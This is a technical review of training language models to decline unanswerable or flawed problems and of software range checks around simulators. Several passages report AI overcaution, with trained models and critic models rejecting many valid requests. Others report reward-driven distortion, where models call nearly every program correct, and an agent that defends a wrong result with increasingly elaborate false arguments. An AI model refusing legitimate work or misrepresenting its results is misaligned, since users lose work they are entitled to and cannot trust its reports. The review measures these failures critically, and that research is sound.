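Under this scheme, a model probably learns to guess from hard but solvable problems, where a guess sometimes scores points, and then guesses on flawed ones too. Flawed problems would not themselves reinforce guessing, since every reply to them scores 0.

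Charging for wrong answers changes the balance. If a wrong answer costs λ and the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is positive only when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model's probability of being right, p, is above one half. Developers can get the same effect by giving a reward of c for declining and zero for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at p = c.

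### Abstention after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench*, released in June 2025, combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. It compares two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built on: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 24% lower on average. It was also lower on the four mathematics and science sets, although s1.1 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 32B on the answerable questions in those sets.

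Both reasoning models learned by imitating written-out reasoning, so they don't directly test the effect of the reward. Tülu 3 is a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Its abstention dropped after the last stage, which rewarded checkable correct answers. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

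In three of the four mathematics and science sets, the developers made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, so those results concern missing data rather than impossible values.

The models date from early 2025 or before. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports a smaller gap in the same direction on a related test. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 declined 52.2% of unanswerable questions, compared with 58.4% for DeepSeek-V3. The drop isn't inevitable, since the best models in Yang and Wang's paired study rejected all 30 flawed problems. The developers of those models have not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference.

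Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect by training four small models themselves. They started from about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable in one of five ways:

- deleting a necessary fact;
- making a necessary fact vague;
- adding unrealistic or conflicting conditions;
- asking about something the problem never mentions;
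- deleting the question itself.

In one problem with conflicting conditions, a polynomial P equals 1 at the points 1, 4, and so on up to 3n − 1, and 0 at the points 2, 5, and so on up to 3n − 2. Counting up from 1 in threes never reaches 3n − 1, which belongs in the second list. For n = 2, P(5) would have to be both 1 and 0. Swapping the two end points removes the conflict, so a careful reader might reasonably treat it as a misprint and correct it, but the training would not reward doing so.

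Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged 87% properly unanswerable. The other 13% either trained the model to decline problems it could have solved or were flawed in some other way. For testing, the researchers used 246 problems that people had verified.

Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't have the answer. Even so, ordinary training on solvable problems cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate from 30% to 8% on a separate set of unanswerable word problems. After this training, the other three models abstained on 0% or 1% of these problems.

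### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mix.

| Model | Declines unanswerable word problems | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Solves school mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
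| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The three larger models changed substantially, but their scores fell by 2 to 5 percentage points on school problems and by 3 to 8 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. A larger share is risky, because at 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

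An engineer can't tell from "I don't know" alone which number to check, so Liang and colleagues also rewarded the explanation. On an unanswerable question, declining scores 0.3, and a second model adds 0.7 if the explanation matches a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "I don't know" scores −1.

That last penalty, for declining a sound problem, greatly affects when declining is the better choice. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem if it is sound, and can explain the flaw if there is one. If q is the probability that the problem is flawed, answering earns 0.5(1 − q) on average, while declining earns q − (1 − q). Declining is then better only when q is above 60%. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 33%. In the experiment, removing the penalty raised the false-alarm rate from 20.4% to 36.2%.

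The penalty also means that a wrong guess scores higher than "I don't know" on a hard but valid problem, so a model trained on this reward learns to decline flawed problems but still guess at hard ones.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 written examples and then applied the reward. The share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share that it declined with a correct explanation rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and its false alarms rose slightly from 18.8%.

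They conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the starting model. But a model trained the same way without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, so learning to decline reduced the accuracy gain by about 10 points. A false alarm on one valid question in five would also be hard to accept in engineering software.

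The starting model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions when its prompt included five worked examples, without any further training, so it evidently already had much of the ability to decline them.

### Training models to decline hard problems

Other researchers reward a model for declining any problem it would probably get wrong. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to prefer correct answers to refusals and refusals to wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 74% to 40%, but correct answers also fell, from 24.6% to 17.0%.

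Arora and colleagues used the same ranking, with 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as declining, and 0 for an error. They found that standard training methods easily went wrong. For example, if c is 0.4, a model that succeeds 20% of the time scores higher by always declining. It then stops making the occasional successful attempts that would teach it to do better.

They replaced the average reward with

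(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of an error. Suppose that c = 0.4, and the model raises its success rate from 1% to 2% by declining less often. The average reward grows by only 0.01 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.006. The new objective grows by 0.6 × ln 2 = 0.42, because the logarithm is steep near zero. The push to attempt problems therefore stays strong even when success is rare.

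The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics and varied c with a phrase in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult school competition, the most cautious setting cut the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. However, these figures imply that the model declined at least 73% of the problems.

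Every AIME problem has an answer, so all of those "cannot solve" replies would count as false alarms in Yang and Wang's mechanics tests, like gpt-oss-120b's reply about computing by hand. A user may well prefer them to wrong answers, but they don't identify an impossible value. Software that reads only "cannot solve" can't tell whether the problem is flawed or the model failed to solve it.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examined how large such rewards should be. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a short program has a bug. The verdict "correct" earns b, and nobody checks it. The verdict "buggy" earns r, but only if the model supplies an input that makes the program fail. If a fraction p of these inputs work, honesty about buggy programs pays better when

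p × r/b > 1.

For one model, p was 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. In general, the model ended up calling nearly everything correct in most runs well below the threshold, but in no run above it.

Too large a reward caused the opposite error. When p × r/b was 3, two code models caught 93% and 87% of the buggy programs but judged only 45% and 52% of the bug-free programs correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. When it was 2, they judged 79% and 78% of the bug-free programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov traced the problem to training updates that made the models more likely to answer "buggy" for a buggy program, because these updates had nearly the same effect for bug-free ones.

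They saw a similar spread with "I don't know" on school mathematics. Their model was right 70.1% of the time, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 0.701/0.299 = 2.3. With a penalty of about 3 it kept answering, but with a penalty of about 9 it almost entirely stopped. By the formula above, it should still have answered any problem it was more than 90% likely to get right. A reward for declining can therefore make a model decline valid problems as well as flawed ones.

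### Transfer to other subjects

After training only on mathematics, the models in Shi and colleagues' experiment declined more unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. This does not establish that the ability to recognize unanswerable questions transferred, because the study included no answerable factual questions. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%.

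Liang and colleagues tested their model on answerable and unanswerable questions from a set it had not trained on. It declined 40.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, and wrongly declined 16.8% of the answerable ones, up from 15.3%. The training appears to carry over, but only modestly. The much larger gain of 59 points came from a test that drew on the same sources as the model's training examples.

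The cautious setting of Arora and colleagues also affected results outside mathematics. On *AbstentionBench*, the trained model's F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. An ordinary model of the same size, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 0.590. These scores can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, because a model that declined every question would score 0.667 on a set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

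Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, tested transfer with illogical requests about medicines. They asked models to write a letter saying that a brand-name drug has new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead, which makes no sense because the two are the same drug. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the drugs' brand and generic names, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter in all 50 cases.

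The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of such requests. The answers came from larger models that had been told they could reject requests and reminded to recall the facts first. The researchers then tested the trained models on requests about cancer drugs. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 100, up from 12 before training, and gave the correct reason for 79. Llama3-8B rejected 99, up from 30, and gave the correct reason for 70. Results were similar for requests about performers, writers and geography.

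The training also made the models reject sensible requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 valid requests, such as letters about genuine drug recalls, and Llama3-8B complied with 12. These results are false-alarm rates of 25% and 40%, although Chen and colleagues describe them as a successful balance. With only 20 requests, the true rates could be from about 9% to 49% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% to 64% for Llama3-8B. The models may have rejected valid requests because all 300 training requests were illogical. Scores on ten general tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

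None of these experiments trained models to refuse harmful requests, so they can't show whether safety training makes a model decline a harmless question about, say, explosive gas mixtures or high voltages. The conflicting measurements of internal refusal directions don't settle that either.

### Transfer to other kinds of flaw

The requests in the drug study covered different subjects, but they all treated two names for one thing as if they referred to different things. A model could learn to look for that pattern and still accept a problem in which a turbine disk spins above its burst speed.

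The unanswerable mathematics problems are more varied, but the same five kinds of flaw appear in training and testing. The main results combine all five, so we can't tell from them whether training on problems with missing facts helps a model detect conflicting conditions. To find out, researchers would have to leave one kind of flaw out of the training and test on that kind alone.

The result from Arora and colleagues is the closest evidence, because their model trained on solvable problems and then declined more unanswerable questions. A general sensitivity to uncertainty may have carried over, but that may not help when the model is confident about an impossible value. A beam problem with an impossible load contains every quantity needed for the calculation, and the familiar formulas produce a believable number. Checking for missing data would not reveal the flaw, nor would checking for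 low confidence if the calculation went smoothly.

### Training models to judge formulas

The most direct test on technical problems comes from Ran and colleagues. They split 70 of their atmospheric and environmental mechanisms into two groups, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other, then swapped the groups. In some runs, the model also had to state whether the standard formula applied, and a correct judgement earned a quarter as much as a correct answer.

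They measured discrimination as

H − F,

where H is the share of out-of-range problems for which the model calls the standard formula invalid, and F is the share of in-range problems for which it does so. A model that always said "invalid" would score 100 − 100 = 0, so blanket suspicion earns nothing. DeepSeek V4 Flash, without this training, scored about 26 points (32% minus 6%).

Qwen3-8B scored 25.3 points higher on mechanisms outside the training group when trained with the judgement reward than when trained on answers alone (95% interval 15.8 to 35.6). For Qwen3.5-9B the difference was 54.9 points (44.3 to 65.4). The skill of judging whether a formula applies can therefore carry over to unfamiliar formulas, at least when the problems have the same layout and the prompt asks for a judgement.

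These differences are not gains over the untrained models. Training on answers alone reduced discrimination by 9.5 and 15.2 points on the mechanisms that the two models learned to solve, so part of the judgement reward's advantage may come from avoiding a similar loss. The preregistered plan also required accuracy with the judgement reward to be within 3 points of accuracy with answer-only training. Neither model met this condition, so Ran and colleagues report the numbers without declaring the test passed. Qwen3.5-9B would have met it with a second run added.

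The models improved much less consistently at solving than at judging. Across the five types of training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on out-of-range problems from the other group rose by only 2 to 9 points, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose by at least 15 points in three of the five. The published results don't report the judgement reward separately, so they can't show whether better judgement led to better answers.

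Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a formula that a model almost never writes. The method compares eight programs for the same problem and learns from the difference between right and wrong ones. If each program has probability p of being right, the chance that a group contains both is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸.

That is 57% when p is 10%, but 4% when p is 0.5%. Of the 14 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved, 13 stayed unsolved in every run that used rewards alone.

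A few worked examples helped far more. Ran and colleagues chose 17 mechanisms that earlier training had failed to teach and randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four example programs, redrawing the assignments for a second run. After training on the examples and further reinforcement learning, accuracy was 61 percentage points higher for mechanisms with examples than for those without. Accuracy averaged 55.0% with one example and 87.5% with four. Training on a sentence that stated the formula, instead of on a program, raised accuracy by only 6.5 points, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

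The same lack of successes to learn from may explain why the smallest model in Shi and colleagues' study needed so many unanswerable problems. It would also explain why written examples helped in Abstain-R1. Without them, the model still learned to decline 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but it gave the right explanation in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 55.1% with them.

This suggests training an engineering model on examples that calculate the limit, compare the given value with it and reject the problem, before rewarding the model for rejecting problems. The examples would also need to include valid problems close to the limit, or the model might learn to reject large loads in general. None of the training runs included problems of this kind.

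### From recognising a flaw to reporting it

If a model already recognises the flaw in a problem, training it to report the flaw could be enough. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models unanswerable mathematics problems and invited them to reply "I don't know". The models declined between 16.9% and 54.2% of the problems. In many other cases, a model repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted that reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly declined at least once in more than half of the cases.

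The interruptions probably overstate what the models had recognised, because each problem offered several chances to say "I don't know" and saying it once was enough to count as a success. The researchers also asked the models why the question was unanswerable, but that wording reveals that the question is flawed.

Their remedy is more convincing. It detects signs in the model's hidden states that a question is unanswerable, then steers the model towards declining. For Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of declined problems from 54.2% to 78.2%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. The model's own weights did not change, so the extra rejections must have relied on information already in the model.

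Bottman and Oblomkov observed the reverse. They studied a model judging whether conclusions followed from given rules. Training with badly chosen rewards made it say that nearly every conclusion followed. A classifier fitted to the model's hidden states before this training could still separate true conclusions from false ones afterwards, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The training had therefore changed the model's answers far more than its internal representation of which conclusions were true.

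The judgement experiments with DeepSeek V4 Flash showed that when a problem still requires a number, the model needs a replacement formula as well as the recognition that the original doesn't apply. A problem with an impossible load is easier in this respect, because the model only has to withhold the answer and set the status to "cannot solve".

Training has so far taught a narrower version of that last step. Shi et al. and Abstain-R1 both rewarded models for writing the exact phrase "I don't know" in a marked box, which a program could read easily, and scored them on the same phrase. Neither tested a different reply format, so a model trained this way might still fill in every field of an engineering form and mark it "solved".

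## Range checks in simulators and other software around the model

Engineers often connect a language model to other software, such as a simulator. The model turns the user's request into a tool call, a structured message with named fields that the software can read. The software runs and returns its results, which the model uses to write a reply. Ordinary code can check the numbers before and after the run, whether or not the model flags a problem.

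### One impossible call

Suppose a user wants 200 kg of syrup that is 40% sugar by mass. Tank A holds 100 kg of 60% syrup, and tank B holds 400 kg of 10% syrup. The model passes these six numbers to a mixing simulator.

The tool's specification can set fixed bounds for each field, for example 0 to 1,000 kg for a mass and 0 to 1 for a sugar fraction. These bounds would catch a negative mass, or a sugar fraction of 40 if the model wrote that instead of 0.40, but all six numbers here are within them.

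Rules that relate several inputs go further. The target can't be sweeter than the sweetest source, and 0.40 is below 0.60. It also can't contain more sugar than the tanks hold. It needs 0.40 × 200 = 80 kg, and the tanks hold 0.60 × 100 + 0.10 × 400 = 100 kg. The call passes both rules but is still impossible, because the sweetest 200 kg available uses all of tank A and 100 kg from tank B:

(0.60 × 100 + 0.10 × 100) / 200 = 0.35.

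The margin is 0.40/0.35 − 1 = +14%. A solver finds this limit by maximising the sugar in the mixture, given what each tank holds. *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains* (2026) uses a similar sequence of checks to ensure that its liquid-mixing problems have solutions. Two simple conditions rule out some impossible problems, and a linear program (an optimisation in which every relation is a straight line) determines whether the remaining problems can be solved.

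Without a solver, the outcome depends on the simulator. A simulator that emptied tank A and topped up from tank B would return 200 kg at 35%. A mass balance would pass, since all 70 kg of sugar that left the tanks ended up in the mixture. Only a comparison with the requested 40% would reveal the problem.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | broken definitions and operating limits on one input | limits that depend on other inputs |
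| Rules relating inputs | known conflicts, or a formula used outside its range | conflicts that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Solver | limits that require calculation | effects missing from its equations |
| Output checks | impossible results, or results that differ from the request | wrong inputs that barely change the checked results |

A rule can also keep a formula within its range of validity. A tool that applies Stokes' law could require particle diameters of at least 126 times the mean free path of air, which keeps the slip correction below 2%. A fixed minimum diameter would not work at every altitude, because the mean free path grows as the air thins.

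### Checking inputs one at a time

A bound in a specification has no effect unless a program enforces it. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model to tokens that keep the tool call valid, but the setting supports only part of the specification language. Structured outputs on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, enforce types such as "number" but not minimum or maximum values, so developers have to check bounds separately.

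Enforcing bounds while the model writes a call could also hide the user's mistake. If a field accepts only values within its bounds, the model has to enter one even when the user's number is outside them, which would replace that number without telling the user. Checking the finished call and returning an error avoids this. The simulated tools in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) do this with ordinary code, which rejects missing or unknown fields, wrong types and out-of-range numbers, and always returns the same error message for the same faulty call.

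Such code covers only what the specification states. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined it with a second language model that also read the task and the tool's description. The code caught every error of form in their test. Depending on which model they used, the second model caught 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, such as entering a company's name where the tool expects its stock ticker.

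*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions by running simulators of climate, influenza and city traffic. In a test with GPT-4o, now an old model, 600 calls led to 30 retries. Wrong field names caused 23 of them, malformed messages 3, and invalid input values only 4. But the researchers had drawn the benchmark's inputs from plausible ranges, so the test shows how often GPT-4o garbled reasonable requests and gives little evidence of how the system would handle impossible ones.

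The published procedure also repeats the request and stops only when the model produces a valid call. If the user's own number is out of range, the model can produce a valid call only by changing that number. A safer loop would let the model retry after a wrong field name but report an invalid value to the user.

The SimulRAG paper reports about 165 explicit errors among about 21,000 individual claims. Roughly 70% of the errors arose when the model misread the simulator's output while revising a claim, and only about 5% arose when it extracted the inputs. A check on the tool call can't catch the misreadings, because they happen after the simulator has run.

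### Writing and following rules

Someone has to write the rules for range checks. In 2025, Górski and colleagues tested whether seven open models could do this by turning manufacturers' limits for vehicles into Python functions. For each range, the functions had to classify one value below it, two inside it and one above it.

| Model | Range rules, first try | Rules relating inputs, first try | Rules relating inputs, after corrections |
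|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 96% | not attempted |
| Codestral 22B | 87% | 88% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 78% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 87% | 44% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B | 23% | 2% | 19% |

The percentages are shares of prompts for which all the rules worked. These models are old, and current ones would probably do better. The models received the limits and only had to translate them, so the test doesn't show whether they would have known the limits without being told. The corrections also relied on test values with known answers, which an engineer would have to supply.

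Accuracy on the range task rose with the number of rules in the prompt. Each prompt included one worked example per rule, so the extra examples may explain the increase.

Models had more trouble following unstated rules. Deng, Xia and colleagues tested models on 28 functions from the programming libraries PyTorch and NumPy in *Can LLMs Implicitly Learn Numeric Parameter Constraints in Data Science APIs?* (2024). When DeepSeek Coder 33B could choose its own data, almost all its calls were valid at low randomness settings. It often chose familiar sizes, such as 3 × 224 × 224, the shape of images in a popular dataset. When the researchers supplied random sizes, accuracy fell quickly for functions with complex rules.

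One function processes images in groups, and the number of groups must divide both the input and output channel counts. With 96 input and 160 output channels, 8 groups would work, but 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 160. When the larger count was between 128 and 255, GPT-4-Turbo chose a valid number about 24% of the time and the other models less than 14%, although 1 is always valid. Letting GPT-4-Turbo reason step by step raised its score above 85%, even with 1 forbidden.

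These results are also dated, but they show why success on common inputs is weak evidence of success on unusual ones. Deng and colleagues graded the answers with a constraint solver, which checks numbers against written rules without running the program. The same solver could check a model's function call before it runs.

### Runs that finish with a wrong parameter

A simulator stops for some bad inputs but not for others. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls the two kinds of error loud and silent. Setting a temperature of 3,000 K instead of 300 K is a loud error because the results are obviously wrong. Setting a time step of 3 femtoseconds instead of 2 is a silent error because the run finishes with plausible data, even though the thermodynamics are wrong.

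In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) planted seven defects in the input for a simulation of underground carbon dioxide storage. They switched off the input checks to see which of them the simulator and the output checks would catch.

- Four defects, including a negative stiffness, stopped the simulator at the start.
- A porosity of 1.8, meaning that pores fill 180% of the rock, ran to completion but failed an output check.
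- A negative rock density ran and passed, because the output check looked at the density of the fluid.
- Giving the sealing layer the permeability of the storage rock also ran and passed.

A range check with fixed bounds catches a negative density. A permeability that is normal for rock but wrong for the layer being modeled is harder to catch, because the software has to compare the value with the request.

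During development, the same team asked for an injection of 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, then monitoring until day 3,650. The generated inputs used 5 or 10 kg/s and continued the injection past day 1,460. The mass balance check passed because the stored gas matched the gas injected. Injecting 10 kg/s until day 3,650 would give a total 12.5 times the amount requested.

A correctly formatted input file can still be wrong. With documentation and examples, all 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's input files had a valid structure, up from 5 of 20 without them, but none produced an acceptable simulation. All 20 attempts succeeded when ordinary code also corrected the files and calculated the starting conditions and well pressures. Taverniers and colleagues had developed this code on the same two problems used in the test, so it may not work as well on new ones.

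In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), 41% to 60% of the runnable inputs from three models had at least one confirmed difference from the requested problem. Of the 180 faulty inputs, 104 had a wrong coefficient. Newer models did not reliably do better. In a separate set, 97 of 143 runnable inputs from GPT-6 Sol (68%) had a confirmed error, compared with 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. An error here means a departure from the request, so many of the wrong values may still be physically possible.

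A missing parameter can be just as hard to notice. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) had agents build device models in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. If an agent leaves a parameter unset, the software uses a starting value instead, gives only a warning and still draws a plausible curve.

One agent's model of a battery-driven motor matched every measurement to within 1.03 times the sensor noise, yet it created energy. The motor's voltage is k₁ω and its torque is k₂i, where ω is the speed and i the current, so

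electrical power converted = k₁ωi, and mechanical power = k₂ωi.

In a real motor of this type, k₁ and k₂ are the same constant. The agent fitted them separately, and over one test its motor model took in 31.4 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kJ of mechanical energy. A power balance on the output catches this error, and a rule that k₁ = k₂ would too, but no bound on either constant would reliably catch it.

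### Asking a model to do the checking

Asking the agent to check its own work is a poor substitute for range checks in software. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a Claude agent that left out the factor that slows a coating's growth as the surface fills up. When challenged, the agent defended its result with increasingly sophisticated but wrong arguments.

A separate model used as a critic can have the opposite problem and flag valid inputs. Taverniers and colleagues tested such a critic on 12 pairs of inputs. One input in each pair was valid, and the other contradicted the request in a way that their ordinary checks didn't cover. The critic found all 12 contradictions but also sent 11 of the 12 valid inputs to a person, a false-alarm rate of 92%. The team left the critic out of its main system.

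### What software checks cost

Ordinary code gives the same result for the same numbers however the user words the request, which is an advantage over a model whose rejections vary from run to run. But the model still has to copy the numbers from the request. If it enters 0.35 instead of 0.40 in the syrup call, the call passes every physical check and the user gets the wrong syrup.

The main drawback is that someone has to know the limit and write it down correctly. Taverniers and colleagues had to write new rules for each kind of physics, and some are loose. One check passes if any permeability in the input is within a factor of 12 of the requested value, so it can catch a unit error but not a value assigned to the wrong layer.

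Strict bounds also block legitimate work. The carbon storage checks require the injection pressure to stay below the rock's fracture pressure. This is sensible for storage, but the same simulator has also modelled hydraulic fracturing, which is meant to break the rock. A 1,000 K ceiling would stop the slip from 300 K to 3,000 K but also prevent a simulation of molten iron. Software should therefore block values that break a definition or a law of physics, but let an authorised person override an operating limit if they record a reason.

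Checks also need testing. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) has a separate feasibility check for each of its 18 tasks, and each check must accept a reference answer and reject planted violations. This tests for both false alarms and misses. A check of the numbers alone still can't establish whether, for example, a design would produce its stated 60 MW.

### A feasibility check before the full answer

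When the limit is too complicated for a simple rule and no solver is available, software could first ask a model whether the request is feasible, and ask for a full answer only if the model says yes. Yang and Wang found that some models correctly identified designs as infeasible when asked directly, but accepted the same designs when asked for a full answer. However, Yang and Wang asked the two questions separately, and no published study appears to have tested them in sequence on engineering problems.

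The closest evidence is mixed. In the atmospheric study by Ran and colleagues, asking models to judge the formula first did not improve their answers, but the problems still required a numerical answer. The carbon storage workflow stopped one request before generating any input, but the reason was a known conflict between two simulator features. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes a gate that checks files and programs to determine whether an agent can start, but its tasks involve computer use, not physical limits.

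The extra question can't reduce rejections of flawed problems if the second step stays the same, because a flawed problem gets through only if both steps accept it. But valid problems also have to pass both steps. If the first step wrongly rejects 5% of them and the second wrongly rejects 4% of the rest, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8%. A useful experiment would measure both this rate and the rejection rate for flawed problems, and include problems where the model has to extract the stated value from a long request.
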